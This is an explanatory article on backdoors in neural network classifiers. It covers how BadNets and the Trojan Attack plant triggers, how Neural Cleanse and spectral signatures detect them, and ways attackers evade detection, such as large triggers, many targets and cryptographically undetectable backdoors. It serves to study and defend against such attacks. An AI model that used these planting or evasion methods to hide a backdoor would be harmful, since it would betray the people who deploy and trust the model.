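# Neural Cleanse and the Detection of Neural Network Backdoors by Trigger Reconstruction

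## Backdoors and how Neural Cleanse searches for them

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into those weights. It appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or condition that the attacker chose. Without the trigger the network works normally, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

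Neural Cleanse, proposed by Wang, Yao and colleagues in 2019, is a method for finding backdoors in image classifiers. For every label a classifier can give, it computes the smallest patch that would force that label onto any image. If one label is far easier to force than the rest, the network probably has a backdoor, and that label's patch is a guess at what the trigger looks like. Using optimisation to reconstruct a possible trigger from the trained model, without having seen the trigger, is called trigger inversion. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST credits Neural Cleanse with the first trigger inversion approach.

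The threat arises because training is expensive. Many organisations pay someone else to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it, and must then trust the supplier about what went into the weights.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which used a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. Gu and colleagues pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs in training images, relabelled those images "speed limit", and trained the network on a mix of altered and unaltered images. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. On images without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on unaltered images. When Gu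 and colleagues photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In this example, the yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the class that a backdoored classifier assigns to any input carrying the trigger. The doctored images are poisoned data, training examples that an attacker altered to implant a backdoor. Clean data means correctly labelled examples without a trigger. The 90.3% is the attack success rate, the share of trigger-carrying inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

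Gu and colleagues relabelled only stop signs, so their example covers fewer inputs than the backdoors Neural Cleanse looks for. Neural Cleanse defines a backdoor as one whose trigger makes the model assign the target label to any input. Wang's slides for the conference talk on Neural Cleanse show a stop sign, a yield sign and a "do not enter" sign, all with the same trigger and all classified as "speed limit".

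An adversarial example can cause the same misclassification in a network that no one has tampered with. It is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to exploit a weakness the network already had. The attacker usually has to compute a new alteration for each image. With a backdoor, the attacker has to get it into the network's weights beforehand but can then use a single trigger across images.

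That distinction is less clear in practice. NIST also describes universal perturbations, single small changes that cause an untampered network to make errors on most images. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report the same problem from their experience with TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. A patch that reliably produces a wrong label may be a trigger or an adversarial example, and the two behave very similarly. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can also look like a backdoored one.

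Most backdoor attacks are a form of data poisoning. In NIST's scheme, availability poisoning degrades a model on all inputs, which makes it fairly easy to notice. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a small number of particular inputs. Backdoor poisoning ties the wrong answer to a trigger, which the attacker can later add to any input. In Wang and colleagues' example, labeling photographs of Obama as Bill Gates is ordinary poisoning, while training the network to answer "Bill Gates" whenever a certain symbol appears near any face creates a backdoor.

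### Two ways to plant a backdoor

Wang and colleagues tested their method against two attacks. The first is BadNets, the attack used in the stop-sign experiment. The attacker picks a trigger and a target label, stamps the trigger onto a random share of the training images, relabels those images with the target label and trains the network as usual. Ideally the attacker would add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the customer normally specifies the architecture, which rules this out. Gu and colleagues showed that training on poisoned data builds the detector into the existing weights. In the traffic-sign network's last layer for extracting visual features, they found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, the attack succeeded when 10% of the training images were poisoned.

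The second is the Trojan Attack, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) designed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* for an attacker who has someone else's trained network but none of its training data. The attacker chooses the outline of the trigger (Liu and colleagues used the Apple logo, among other shapes) and selects an internal neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. Gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a set of numbers to reduce an error, then adjusts the pixels inside the outline until the neuron responds strongly. In one example, the neuron's value rose from 0.1 to 10.

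The attacker next has to make substitute training images. For each person on a face-recognition network's list, Liu and colleagues started with an average of many faces and adjusted its pixels until the network confidently identified it as that person. The resulting images mostly look nothing like the people, but they work as training data. Finally, the attacker retrains the layers between the chosen neuron and the output on pairs of images. In each pair, one image is plain and has its own label, and the other is stamped with the trigger and given the target label. The whole process takes minutes to hours. Liu and colleagues had also tried an arbitrary logo as the trigger, but it worked poorly because such a logo slightly affects many neurons without strongly affecting any.

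The two attacks pose somewhat different problems for a detector. A BadNets trigger is an arbitrary pattern that the network has learned to recognise. The Trojan Attack builds on responses the network already had, and Wang and colleagues found that a wider range of patterns can then set off the backdoor. Trigger inversion may therefore return a pattern that activates the backdoor but looks quite unlike the original trigger.

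### What the defender has

Wang and colleagues assume that the defender is the customer, who has the trained network, clean test data, and enough computing power to run and modify the network. The customer has never seen the trigger, if there is one, and lacks the training data, so cannot use defences that inspect that data for suspicious examples.

Some simpler tactics fail too. The defender can't scan incoming images for triggers without knowing what to look for, since a trigger can take any shape. Finding a backdoor by inspecting the neurons would require a better understanding of network internals than anyone had. Liu and colleagues had suggested that a backdoored network might mislabel clean images as the target label more often than as other labels. Wang and colleagues tried to detect backdoors this way, but the method consistently failed on one of their backdoored traffic-sign models.

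### A backdoor as a shortcut

A geometric idea replaced these tactics. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space that the network divides into regions, one for each label. Moving an image of a stop sign into the "yield" region normally takes a substantial change. Moving every image there with the same patch takes a larger one, because the patch has to outweigh whatever each image shows. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so adding the trigger to any image is enough to move it into the target label's region.

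Write δ(all→t) for the smallest change that moves all inputs to the target label t, and |T| for the size of the trigger. Then

δ(all→t) ≤ |T|

The reason is close to trivial. The trigger is itself a change that does the job, so the smallest such change can be no larger than the trigger. (A trigger that works on only 97% of images satisfies the inequality approximately.)

The method also needs |T| to be much smaller than δ(all→i) for every other label i, which is not guaranteed. It assumes that attackers will prefer small triggers, which people are less likely to notice, and that no small patch will force a label the attacker did not target. If these assumptions hold, the defender can find the backdoor by estimating δ for each label and looking for an abnormally low value.

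### Reconstructing a trigger for each label

To estimate δ, Wang and colleagues first write down what it means to stamp a trigger on an image:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original image and x′ the stamped one. The pattern Δ is a full-sized image that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m is a grid with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and at 0.5 the two blend equally. Intermediate values let the mask change gradually, so that gradient descent can find which way to adjust it.

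For a label y under suspicion, the method then searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over a set of clean images. The network's prediction for the stamped image is f(x′), and ℓ is the classification loss, which is high when the network gives y a low probability and falls towards zero as the network becomes certain of y. The term |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, which here is just the sum of all its entries. An opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. One mask and one pattern have to serve for all the images at once, so an alteration that works only on a single photograph is of no use. The objective counts the area the patch covers and puts no price on its colours.

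The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is too high, a tiny mask that changes no predictions gives the lowest loss. If it is too low, the mask can spread across the image. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the run so that more than 99% of the stamped images receive the label under test, and they report that detection is not sensitive to the exact percentage. Keeping the success rate steady makes the norms comparable across labels. Each norm is still an estimate, since gradient descent may not find the smallest possible patch.

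In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues took the images for this search from the training set, even though the defender would not have it. They repeated the detection runs with half of the test images instead and got similar results.

The method repeats the search for every label, so its running time grows with the number of labels. For a network that recognises 1,283 faces, each label took 14.6 seconds on average and the full scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. For the most complicated models, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues added a faster variant. The first few steps of the optimisation give a rough ranking of the labels, so they finish the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels and for another 100 chosen at random, which they use to estimate a typical norm. This reduced the time for the face network to 1.3 hours.

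### Deciding which label stands out

The scan produces one mask norm per label. To test whether the smallest is abnormally small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the norms' distances from their median. They multiply it by 1.4826 so that it matches the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its norm from the median, divided by this scaled deviation. They mark a label as a likely target if its norm is below the median and its index is above 2.

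For example, a hypothetical network with ten labels might have mask norms with a median of 97.5 and a median absolute deviation of 12.5, or about 18.5 after scaling.

| Mask norm | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 85.5 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 17.5 | 0.9 |
| 85 | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 105 | 7.5 | 0.4 |
| 110 | 12.5 | 0.7 |
| 115 | 17.5 | 0.9 |
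| 120 | 22.5 | 1.2 |

The method flags the label with norm 12 but not the one with norm 80. The same test with the mean and standard deviation would have given the suspicious label a score of only about 2.6, because the extreme value, which has little effect on medians, pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation.

According to Wang and colleagues, a label that scores above 2 has a better than 95% probability of being an outlier. But even if the norms of a clean network followed a normal distribution, about one label in 44 would fall that far below the centre by chance, so a clean network that classifies 43 types of traffic sign would produce roughly one false flag on average. The norms also need not follow a normal distribution, since they can't go below zero and, as the paper acknowledges, their distribution is asymmetric. It seems safer to treat 2 as a working convention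 that separated the backdoored models from the clean ones in the paper's own tests.

Any fixed threshold trades missed backdoors against false alarms, so later evaluations, including TrojAI's, often report the AUROC. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

### What the method takes for granted

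Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small compared with the patches that the other labels need. In the invented example, the cut-off is a norm of about 60. If the smallest patch that activated the backdoor had a norm of 65, its label would score about 1.8 and would not be flagged.

It also assumes a fixed pattern, because the same m and Δ must work for every image. Some of the triggers in TrojAI were colour changes over the whole picture, such as a sepia tone, which the organisers nicknamed "instagram" triggers. A compact patch cannot reproduce such a filter. Reese and colleagues also describe semantic backdoors, whose trigger occurs naturally in the scene, such as a red car, so the attacker stamps nothing on the image.

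Neural Cleanse also assumes that a trigger sends all inputs to one target label. One of the attacks in the BadNets paper had already violated this assumption, because its trigger made the network read each handwritten digit as the next digit up. A trigger that works only on stop signs causes a related problem, since the search looks for a patch that converts all images. Wang and colleagues propose searching every pair of source and target labels separately, which worked in a small test on digits. This takes 1,806 searches instead of 43 for the 43 traffic signs, and about 1.6 million for the 1,283 faces, or roughly nine months on the same processor at the same speed. They suggest that a divide-and-conquer search could greatly reduce the computation, but leave the detailed evaluation to future work.

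The outlier test works only if most labels are free of backdoors. Suppose the attacker in the invented example had planted five backdoors, each with a norm of 12, and the other five labels had norms from 100 to 120. The median drops to 56, the median absolute deviation rises to 44, and every backdoored label scores about 0.7. The test no longer flags any label, although the reconstructed triggers are as small as before and might well look suspicious to a person inspecting them. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker who values stealth is unlikely to plant so many backdoors.

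Finally, Neural Cleanse needs a list of outputs short enough to try one by one. It can easily handle 43 traffic signs, and the variant that needs less computation can handle a few thousand faces. A model that writes free text has no such list, and its input consists of separate words or word fragments, which can't be blended the way the stamping formula blends pixels.

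## Controlled experiments: Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six image classifiers with known backdoors. They made four with the BadNets attack: an MNIST handwritten-digit classifier, a classifier for 43 German traffic signs, and two face-recognition networks, YouTube Face with 1,283 people and PubFig with 65. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering 1–2% of the image, and they poisoned 10–20% of the training images. The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, recognise 2,622 faces. Liu and colleagues had built them with the Trojan Attack, using triggers that covered 7% of the image. All six triggers worked on at least 97% of images.

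The most suspicious label had an anomaly index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2, the cut-off, in every clean counterpart. The sample is small, and the two Trojan Attack models share one clean original, which reduces it slightly further.

Neural Cleanse also flagged 23 labels in YouTube Face and one in Trojan Square that had no backdoor. A user could still have picked out the right label, since the real target had the smallest reconstructed trigger in every model. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra flags do little harm, because the flagged labels are unusually easy to force and repairing them too reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is reassuring if the user already knows that the model has a backdoor. But a single false flag would make an untampered model look backdoored, and five clean networks are too few to show how often that happens.

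### What the reconstructed triggers looked like

Wang and colleagues compared each reconstructed trigger with the attacker's trigger by mask norm and by the neurons each activated. To compare the neurons, they listed the 1% in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to each trigger, then divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one.

| Model | Norm of original trigger | Norm of reconstruction | Neuron overlap |
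|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the original trigger and looked roughly like it, with some pixels missing or the wrong colour. In the two Trojan Attack models, it appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different and was 6 to 11 times smaller. All six reconstructed triggers still produced the target label at least 97.5% of the time.

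The mismatch has two causes. The search penalises size, so it drops any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. The network also may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, in which case some other pattern can activate the backdoor more efficiently. The second effect is probably stronger in the Trojan Attack models, whose backdoors respond to a wider range of patterns because the attack also disturbs neurons it does not target.

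### Three ways to repair a model

Wang and colleagues used the reconstructions to build three repairs. The first filters incoming images. It measures the average activity of the neurons that respond most to the reconstructed trigger, and rejects any image that raises that average above a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of trigger-carrying images in the BadNets models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack models, where the reconstructed and original triggers activate largely different neurons.

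The second repair, pruning, sets the output of those neurons to zero. The top 1% of neurons are enough to activate the backdoor, but pruning only those does not disable it, because lower-ranked neurons can also activate it. In the traffic-sign model, Wang and colleagues had to prune about 30% of the layer to bring attack success close to zero, which lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The YouTube Face model has only 160 neurons in that layer, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead worked much better, reducing attack success to below 1% in all four BadNets models while lowering accuracy by less than 0.8%.

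Pruning failed on Trojan Square. After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the original still worked 87.3% of the time. A real defender, who has only the reconstruction to test with, would have concluded that the repair had mostly succeeded.

The third repair, unlearning, worked best. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training images (all of them for PubFig, which has few) and stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of that sample, keeping the correct labels. They then trained the network on the sample for one pass. For comparison, they retrained each model on clean images alone. The attack success rates below were measured with the attacker's original trigger.

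| Model | Attack success before | After unlearning | After clean retraining | Accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% | 98.5%, 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 96.5%, 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% | 97.5%, 97.9% |
| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% | 95.7%, 97.4% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% | 70.8%, 79.2% |
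| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.4%, 78.8% |

Unlearning cut attack success to 6.7% or less in every model. Retraining on clean data alone barely affected the BadNets backdoors, so the reduction in those models came from using the reconstructed trigger. The Trojan Attack backdoors mostly disappeared with clean retraining alone, perhaps because they depend on a few finely tuned neurons that ordinary training soon resets. Unlearning with the attacker's real trigger worked only slightly better overall than with the reconstructed one.

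As in the main detection runs, the images for unlearning came from the original training set, so a defender would have to use some of the clean test images instead.

### Where detection broke down

Wang and colleagues also tested backdoors designed to violate the method's assumptions. Neural Cleanse still detected backdoors with more complicated triggers: squares of random colours in all four BadNets models, and triangles and checkerboards in the traffic-sign model.

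Making the trigger larger did help the attacker evade detection. On the traffic-sign model, which uses 32-by-32-pixel images, the outlier test failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how large a patch it takes to make the model assign images to the other labels. It was 18% of the image for MNIST, which has ten labels, and 39% for YouTube Face. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find a large trigger that is hard to notice.

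The outlier test also failed on the traffic-sign model when more than 8 of the 43 labels were backdoor targets. The limits for the other models were 3 of 10 labels on MNIST, 24 of 65 on PubFig and 375 of 1,283 on YouTube Face. The search still reconstructed triggers that looked like the originals, so a defender could skip detection and repair every label as a precaution. When all 43 traffic signs had backdoors, this reduced average attack success to 2.8%.

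When several triggers cause the same label, one search finds only one of them. Wang and colleagues backdoored the traffic-sign model with nine such triggers, identical white squares at different positions in the image. One round of detection and repair removed one trigger, but three rounds reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%.

### Spectral signatures: searching the training data

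A defender who still has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) consider an attacker who adds poisoned examples to a dataset but never handles the network that the victim trains on it.

Their method relies on what the network does with a poisoned image. Suppose the attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The mark is the best available evidence for that label, so training should teach the network to amplify it. In the network's later layers, marked planes should then look quite different from real birds, even though both have the label "bird". Tran and colleagues measure this difference in an image's representation, the list of numbers that one of those later layers produces for it. The algorithm has five steps:

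1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all examples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the result, which is the direction in which the representations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection on that direction, ((R(x) − R̂)·v)², where R(x) is its representation and R̂ is the average for the label.
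5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5ε of them as a share of the class, and train a new network from scratch on the rest. Here ε is an upper limit on how much of a class the defender thinks could be poisoned.

The defender does not know which label the attacker chose, so the algorithm applies step 5 to every class. With ten classes of 5,000 images and a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of them are clean.

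*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same idea but uses a standard clustering algorithm to split each class's representations into two groups. The method typically treats an unusually small group as suspicious.

### Why rare poison is harder to separate

Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate the two groups if the group averages are far enough apart. Write μ_D for the average representation of the clean examples in a class and μ_W for that of the poisoned ones. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε the poisoned share. The sufficient condition is

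‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If it holds, there is a cut-off such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples lie below it. Filtering at this cut-off may therefore still miss a few poisoned examples.

The squared distance must be at least 60σ² for ε = 10% (a distance of about 7.7σ) and at least 120σ² for ε = 5% (about 11σ). Rarer poison needs a wider gap because step 3 finds the direction of greatest variance, and a poisoned group adds ε(1 − ε) times the squared distance to the variance along the line between the two averages. The factor ε(1 − ε) is 0.09 at 10% and 0.0475 at 5%. If the poison adds too little variance, the top singular vector may instead align with an ordinary difference, such as that between birds in flight and birds on the ground.

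The condition is stricter than necessary in practice. Tran and colleagues report how far poisoned planes shifted the average of the bird class and how much the clean birds varied. A rough calculation from those figures puts the squared distance at about a quarter of what the condition requires, yet the algorithm removed all but seven of the 500 poisoned images in the corresponding test. The theorem helps to explain why the method can work, but a defender could not use it to certify a dataset as clean, partly because the calculation requires knowing which images are poisoned.

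### Results on small photographs

Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Their triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L. Each attack added images from one class to another, in numbers equal to 5% or 10% of the target class.

In the main tests where the attack initially succeeded more than 95% of the time, the removal step left at most four poisoned images. After retraining, the trigger usually worked about as rarely as it did on a network trained without poisoned data. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, even though the removal step also discarded thousands of clean images. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, which supports the idea that training amplifies the trigger.

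The weakest result came from 250 marked planes labelled as birds. The algorithm missed 57 of them, yet attack success fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. Apparently 57 images were too few to reinstall the backdoor. The original backdoor was fairly weak, since Tran and colleagues count a backdoor as successfully installed only at around 90% attack success. A network that has learned a trigger poorly presumably amplifies it less, which makes the poisoned images harder to find.

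The method may be most vulnerable to clean images that happen to be unusual. A NIPS (now NeurIPS) reviewer of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) objected that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether harmless outliers, or classes made up of very different groups, would mislead the algorithm. The reviewer also criticised them for not considering an attacker who adapts to the defence and for relying on one dataset and one architecture.

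The published paper partly addresses this with results for a second architecture and a test in which cats and dogs form a single class called "pets". The algorithm removed every poisoned image from the pets class. But cats and dogs are both large groups, and a small group, such as a rare breed among thousands of ordinary dogs, is a harder case. If that breed produces the top singular vector, the algorithm could delete the breed's images and leave the poisoned ones in place. Average accuracy might hardly change, so it is a poor check for this damage.

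### Spectral signatures in 2026

Newer tests have found that the method can also fail when too much of the data is poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, ran the original scoring rule on CIFAR-10 with a simple square trigger. The AUROC, calculated here over images rather than models, was 0.93 with 1% of the whole dataset poisoned, 0.81 with 5% and 0.55 with 10%. At 10%, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time.

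Part of this decline comes from how Tamang calculated the figures. Tamang ranked each image within its own class before pooling the classes, so every clean class contributed some highly ranked images. Even a perfect ordering of the target class would have scored only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The first two results are close to these maximums, but the third is a real failure because it falls well below its maximum.

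Poisoning 10% of the dataset gives the target label to 5,000 images, in addition to the 5,000 clean ones that already have it. The class average then lies halfway between the clean and poisoned images, so both groups are equally far from it and receive similar scores. Tran and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it assumes ε is below one half. An attacker who can add that much poison to a single class can therefore defeat the original method with the most basic trigger, although a defender who checked the class sizes would notice that one had doubled.

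Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested SPECTRE against twelve attacks. SPECTRE is a 2021 successor to spectral signatures that uses a more robust estimate of how the representations vary. They gave SPECTRE the target label and the number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know. Even so, it found only 86% of the poisoned images on average on CIFAR-10, and about 66% on two datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of the images from a BadNets attack but 54% of those from WaNet, which slightly warps the whole picture instead of adding a patch.

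Some of the worst results on CIFAR-100 again involve classes in which half the images were poisoned. The dataset has 500 training images per class, and four of the attacks poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the dataset. SPECTRE found fewer than 30% of the poisoned images in three of those four attacks. Yang and colleagues' own detector found more than 98% of the poisoned images in every test, but it needs about 30 trusted clean images per class.

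### Which defender can use which method

Someone who downloads a finished model can run Neural Cleanse but not spectral signatures, which needs the poisoned training set. Someone who trains a network on data collected from strangers can use either method. Neural Cleanse needs a set of clean images that the defender trusts. Spectral signatures instead needs an estimate of how much of the training data could be poisoned at most, and enough computing power to train the network twice.

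Neural Cleanse judges whether a model has a backdoor, identifies the suspected target label and reconstructs a candidate trigger for use in the repair. Spectral signatures removes suspicious examples from the training data and trains a new network on the rest. It does not determine whether the data was poisoned, since it removes the same number of examples either way. Because it does not have to reconstruct the trigger, it is not defeated simply because a trigger is large or works on only one source class. All of Tran and colleagues' attacks used a single source class, and Neural Cleanse would need to search over pairs of labels to detect them. Spectral signatures cannot be used against the Trojan Attack, because the defender never receives the poisoned images.

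## Later tests: evasion, false alarms and blind competitions

Neural Cleanse did best on compact patches that worked on every image. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested it on five kinds of backdoor, using 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each. It classified 88% of models correctly for these patches, but only 53% for patches that worked on a single source class. Accuracy was 55% and 45% for two photo filters, and 65% for the warping attack WaNet. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 40 models per test, 65% is weak evidence that it can detect WaNet.

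On the WaNet model that Cheng and colleagues illustrate, the search returned a patch so large that it resembled ordinary features of the target class. Most networks would similarly classify a picture as a cat if a whole cat were pasted onto it. The patch's size was not unusual, so the outlier test did not flag it.

Scanners built for other triggers were just as narrow. ABS, a 2019 method that combines trigger inversion with a search for suspicious neurons, has a setting for photo filters. With that setting, it reached 90% on the Nashville filter, which simply shifts the values in one colour channel, but 60% on the Toaster filter.

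### Searching for filters and warps

One response was to look for the backdoor in the network's internal representation as well as in the pixels. A warp changes different pixels in every picture, but a backdoored network still has to recognise it. In the later layers, images with the trigger therefore have nearly the same values along certain directions, whatever else they show. FeatureRE, which Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI programme's final report, searches for a change to the image that produces both this pattern and the target label. Its developers report 93% detection accuracy in tests that included BadNets and WaNet.

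Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, generalised the stamping formula itself:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·Δ)

Here φ converts the image into another representation, the mask m and pattern Δ act on that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into an image. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. A filter or a warp has no compact form in pixels, but it may be a small, fixed change under a suitable φ. The defender does not know which φ is suitable, so UNICORN trains two neural networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while it optimises the mask and pattern.

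With that much freedom, the search could repaint every picture as a member of the target class. UNICORN therefore requires the altered picture to look much like the original and limits the mask to about 10% of the new description. It also checks that the change acts like a backdoor inside the network by combining a small set of activations from a stamped picture with the remaining activations from a different, clean picture. The network must still give the target label. When Wang, Mei and colleagues removed this last requirement in one set of tests, the reconstructed triggers' average success rate fell from 94% to 65%.

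They also compared UNICORN with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. The figures below are the share of test images that each reconstructed trigger made the model classify as the target label.

| Attacker's trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4% | 99.6% |
| Three photo filters | 63.6–73.9% | 94.6–97.5% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 61.9% | 99.95% |
| Coarser colour values (BppAttack) | 55.8% | 99.3% |

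This comparison covers only models known to have a backdoor. A detector must also avoid finding equally good triggers in clean models, and a search that allows more kinds of change has more chances to find one.

### Natural triggers

Neural Cleanse assumes that no small patch will force a label the attacker did not target. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found many exceptions. They downloaded 56 models trained normally on clean data and found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65.

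In one classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, adding a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels caused the model to assign the same label to 93.8% of 50,000 test images. The patch covered less than 1% of the picture and had about a fifth of the area of the implanted trigger that Tao and colleagues used for comparison. In a model that rates film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the rating of 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues attribute such natural triggers mainly to the composition of the training data.

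Such a discovery is a false alarm if the user wants to know whether someone sabotaged the model. But it reveals a real weakness, which matters when deciding whether to deploy the model, because an attacker can exploit a natural trigger without touching the training data.

Ex-Ray tries to separate natural triggers from implanted ones. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that turns images of class V into class T. Ex-Ray first distinguishes the two classes by looking for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between V and T images, also swap the labels. It then makes the same comparison between plain V images and V images with the patch. If the two sets of neurons mostly overlap, the patch is probably just supplying the features that normally distinguish T from V, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. According to its developers' summary in the TrojAI report, this check improved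 the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17–41%. An attacker could presumably try to defeat Ex-Ray with a trigger that resembles the target class.

### Faster scans

K-Arm aims to reduce the time spent trying every label. It works on one label at a time and repeatedly chooses which to work on next, favouring labels whose reconstructed trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so a label that starts badly can still be chosen later. This matters because in one TrojAI model, the real target's trigger was still larger than many others in the fifth round of optimisation and only stood out later. K-Arm's developers report that it cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, with slightly better accuracy.

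All these methods still rely on gradients to guide the search, and attackers can train backdoors to resist gradient-based search.

### Two theoretical limits

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors evade every efficient test. One of their results applies to any classifier, provided the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model, which then answers normally unless tiny changes to the input encode a valid signature. To find even one input that activates the backdoor, the defender would have to forge a signature. Each image needs its own signature, so there is no common patch to reconstruct.

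This proof assumes only that secure signature schemes exist. If someone broke one scheme, the attacker could switch to another. But a defender with access to the weights, which Neural Cleanse requires, might notice the checker.

Another result holds even if the defender sees every weight and all the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. In a random Fourier feature model, the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker draws them from a distribution with a secret direction, and shifting any input along that direction reverses the model's answer. To tell these weights from ordinary random ones, the defender would have to solve continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because an efficient solution would also solve long-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.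 Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple network with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

Both hardness assumptions are unproven, and the two constructions do not show that an attacker can hide a backdoor this well in the deep image classifiers that Neural Cleanse examines.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, identified a limit on detection that does not depend on cryptography. Suppose some training photographs labelled "dog" contain a tennis ball, and the network learns to classify any image containing one as "dog". An attacker may have added those photographs, or dog owners may have taken them. The dataset and the trained network could be identical in both cases, so no test of either could reveal which had happened.

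Every detector therefore needs some assumption about how backdoors differ from natural features. Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being an unusually small patch. Khaddaj and colleagues propose instead that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by how much one more training example with the feature changes the network's output on other examples that have it. Their method works when the backdoor is the strongest feature, but an attacker could choose a weaker trigger.

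### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The cryptographic result was one reason for a public competition on how hard backdoors are to detect in practice. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the competition. For the detection task, the organisers trained 3,000 image classifiers on four datasets and planted backdoors in half of them. The triggers were either patches or faint patterns blended into the whole image, and the organisers deliberately made the backdoors harder to detect than standard ones. Entrants received a third of the networks with labels marking which were backdoored, and the final ranking used another third whose labels stayed secret.

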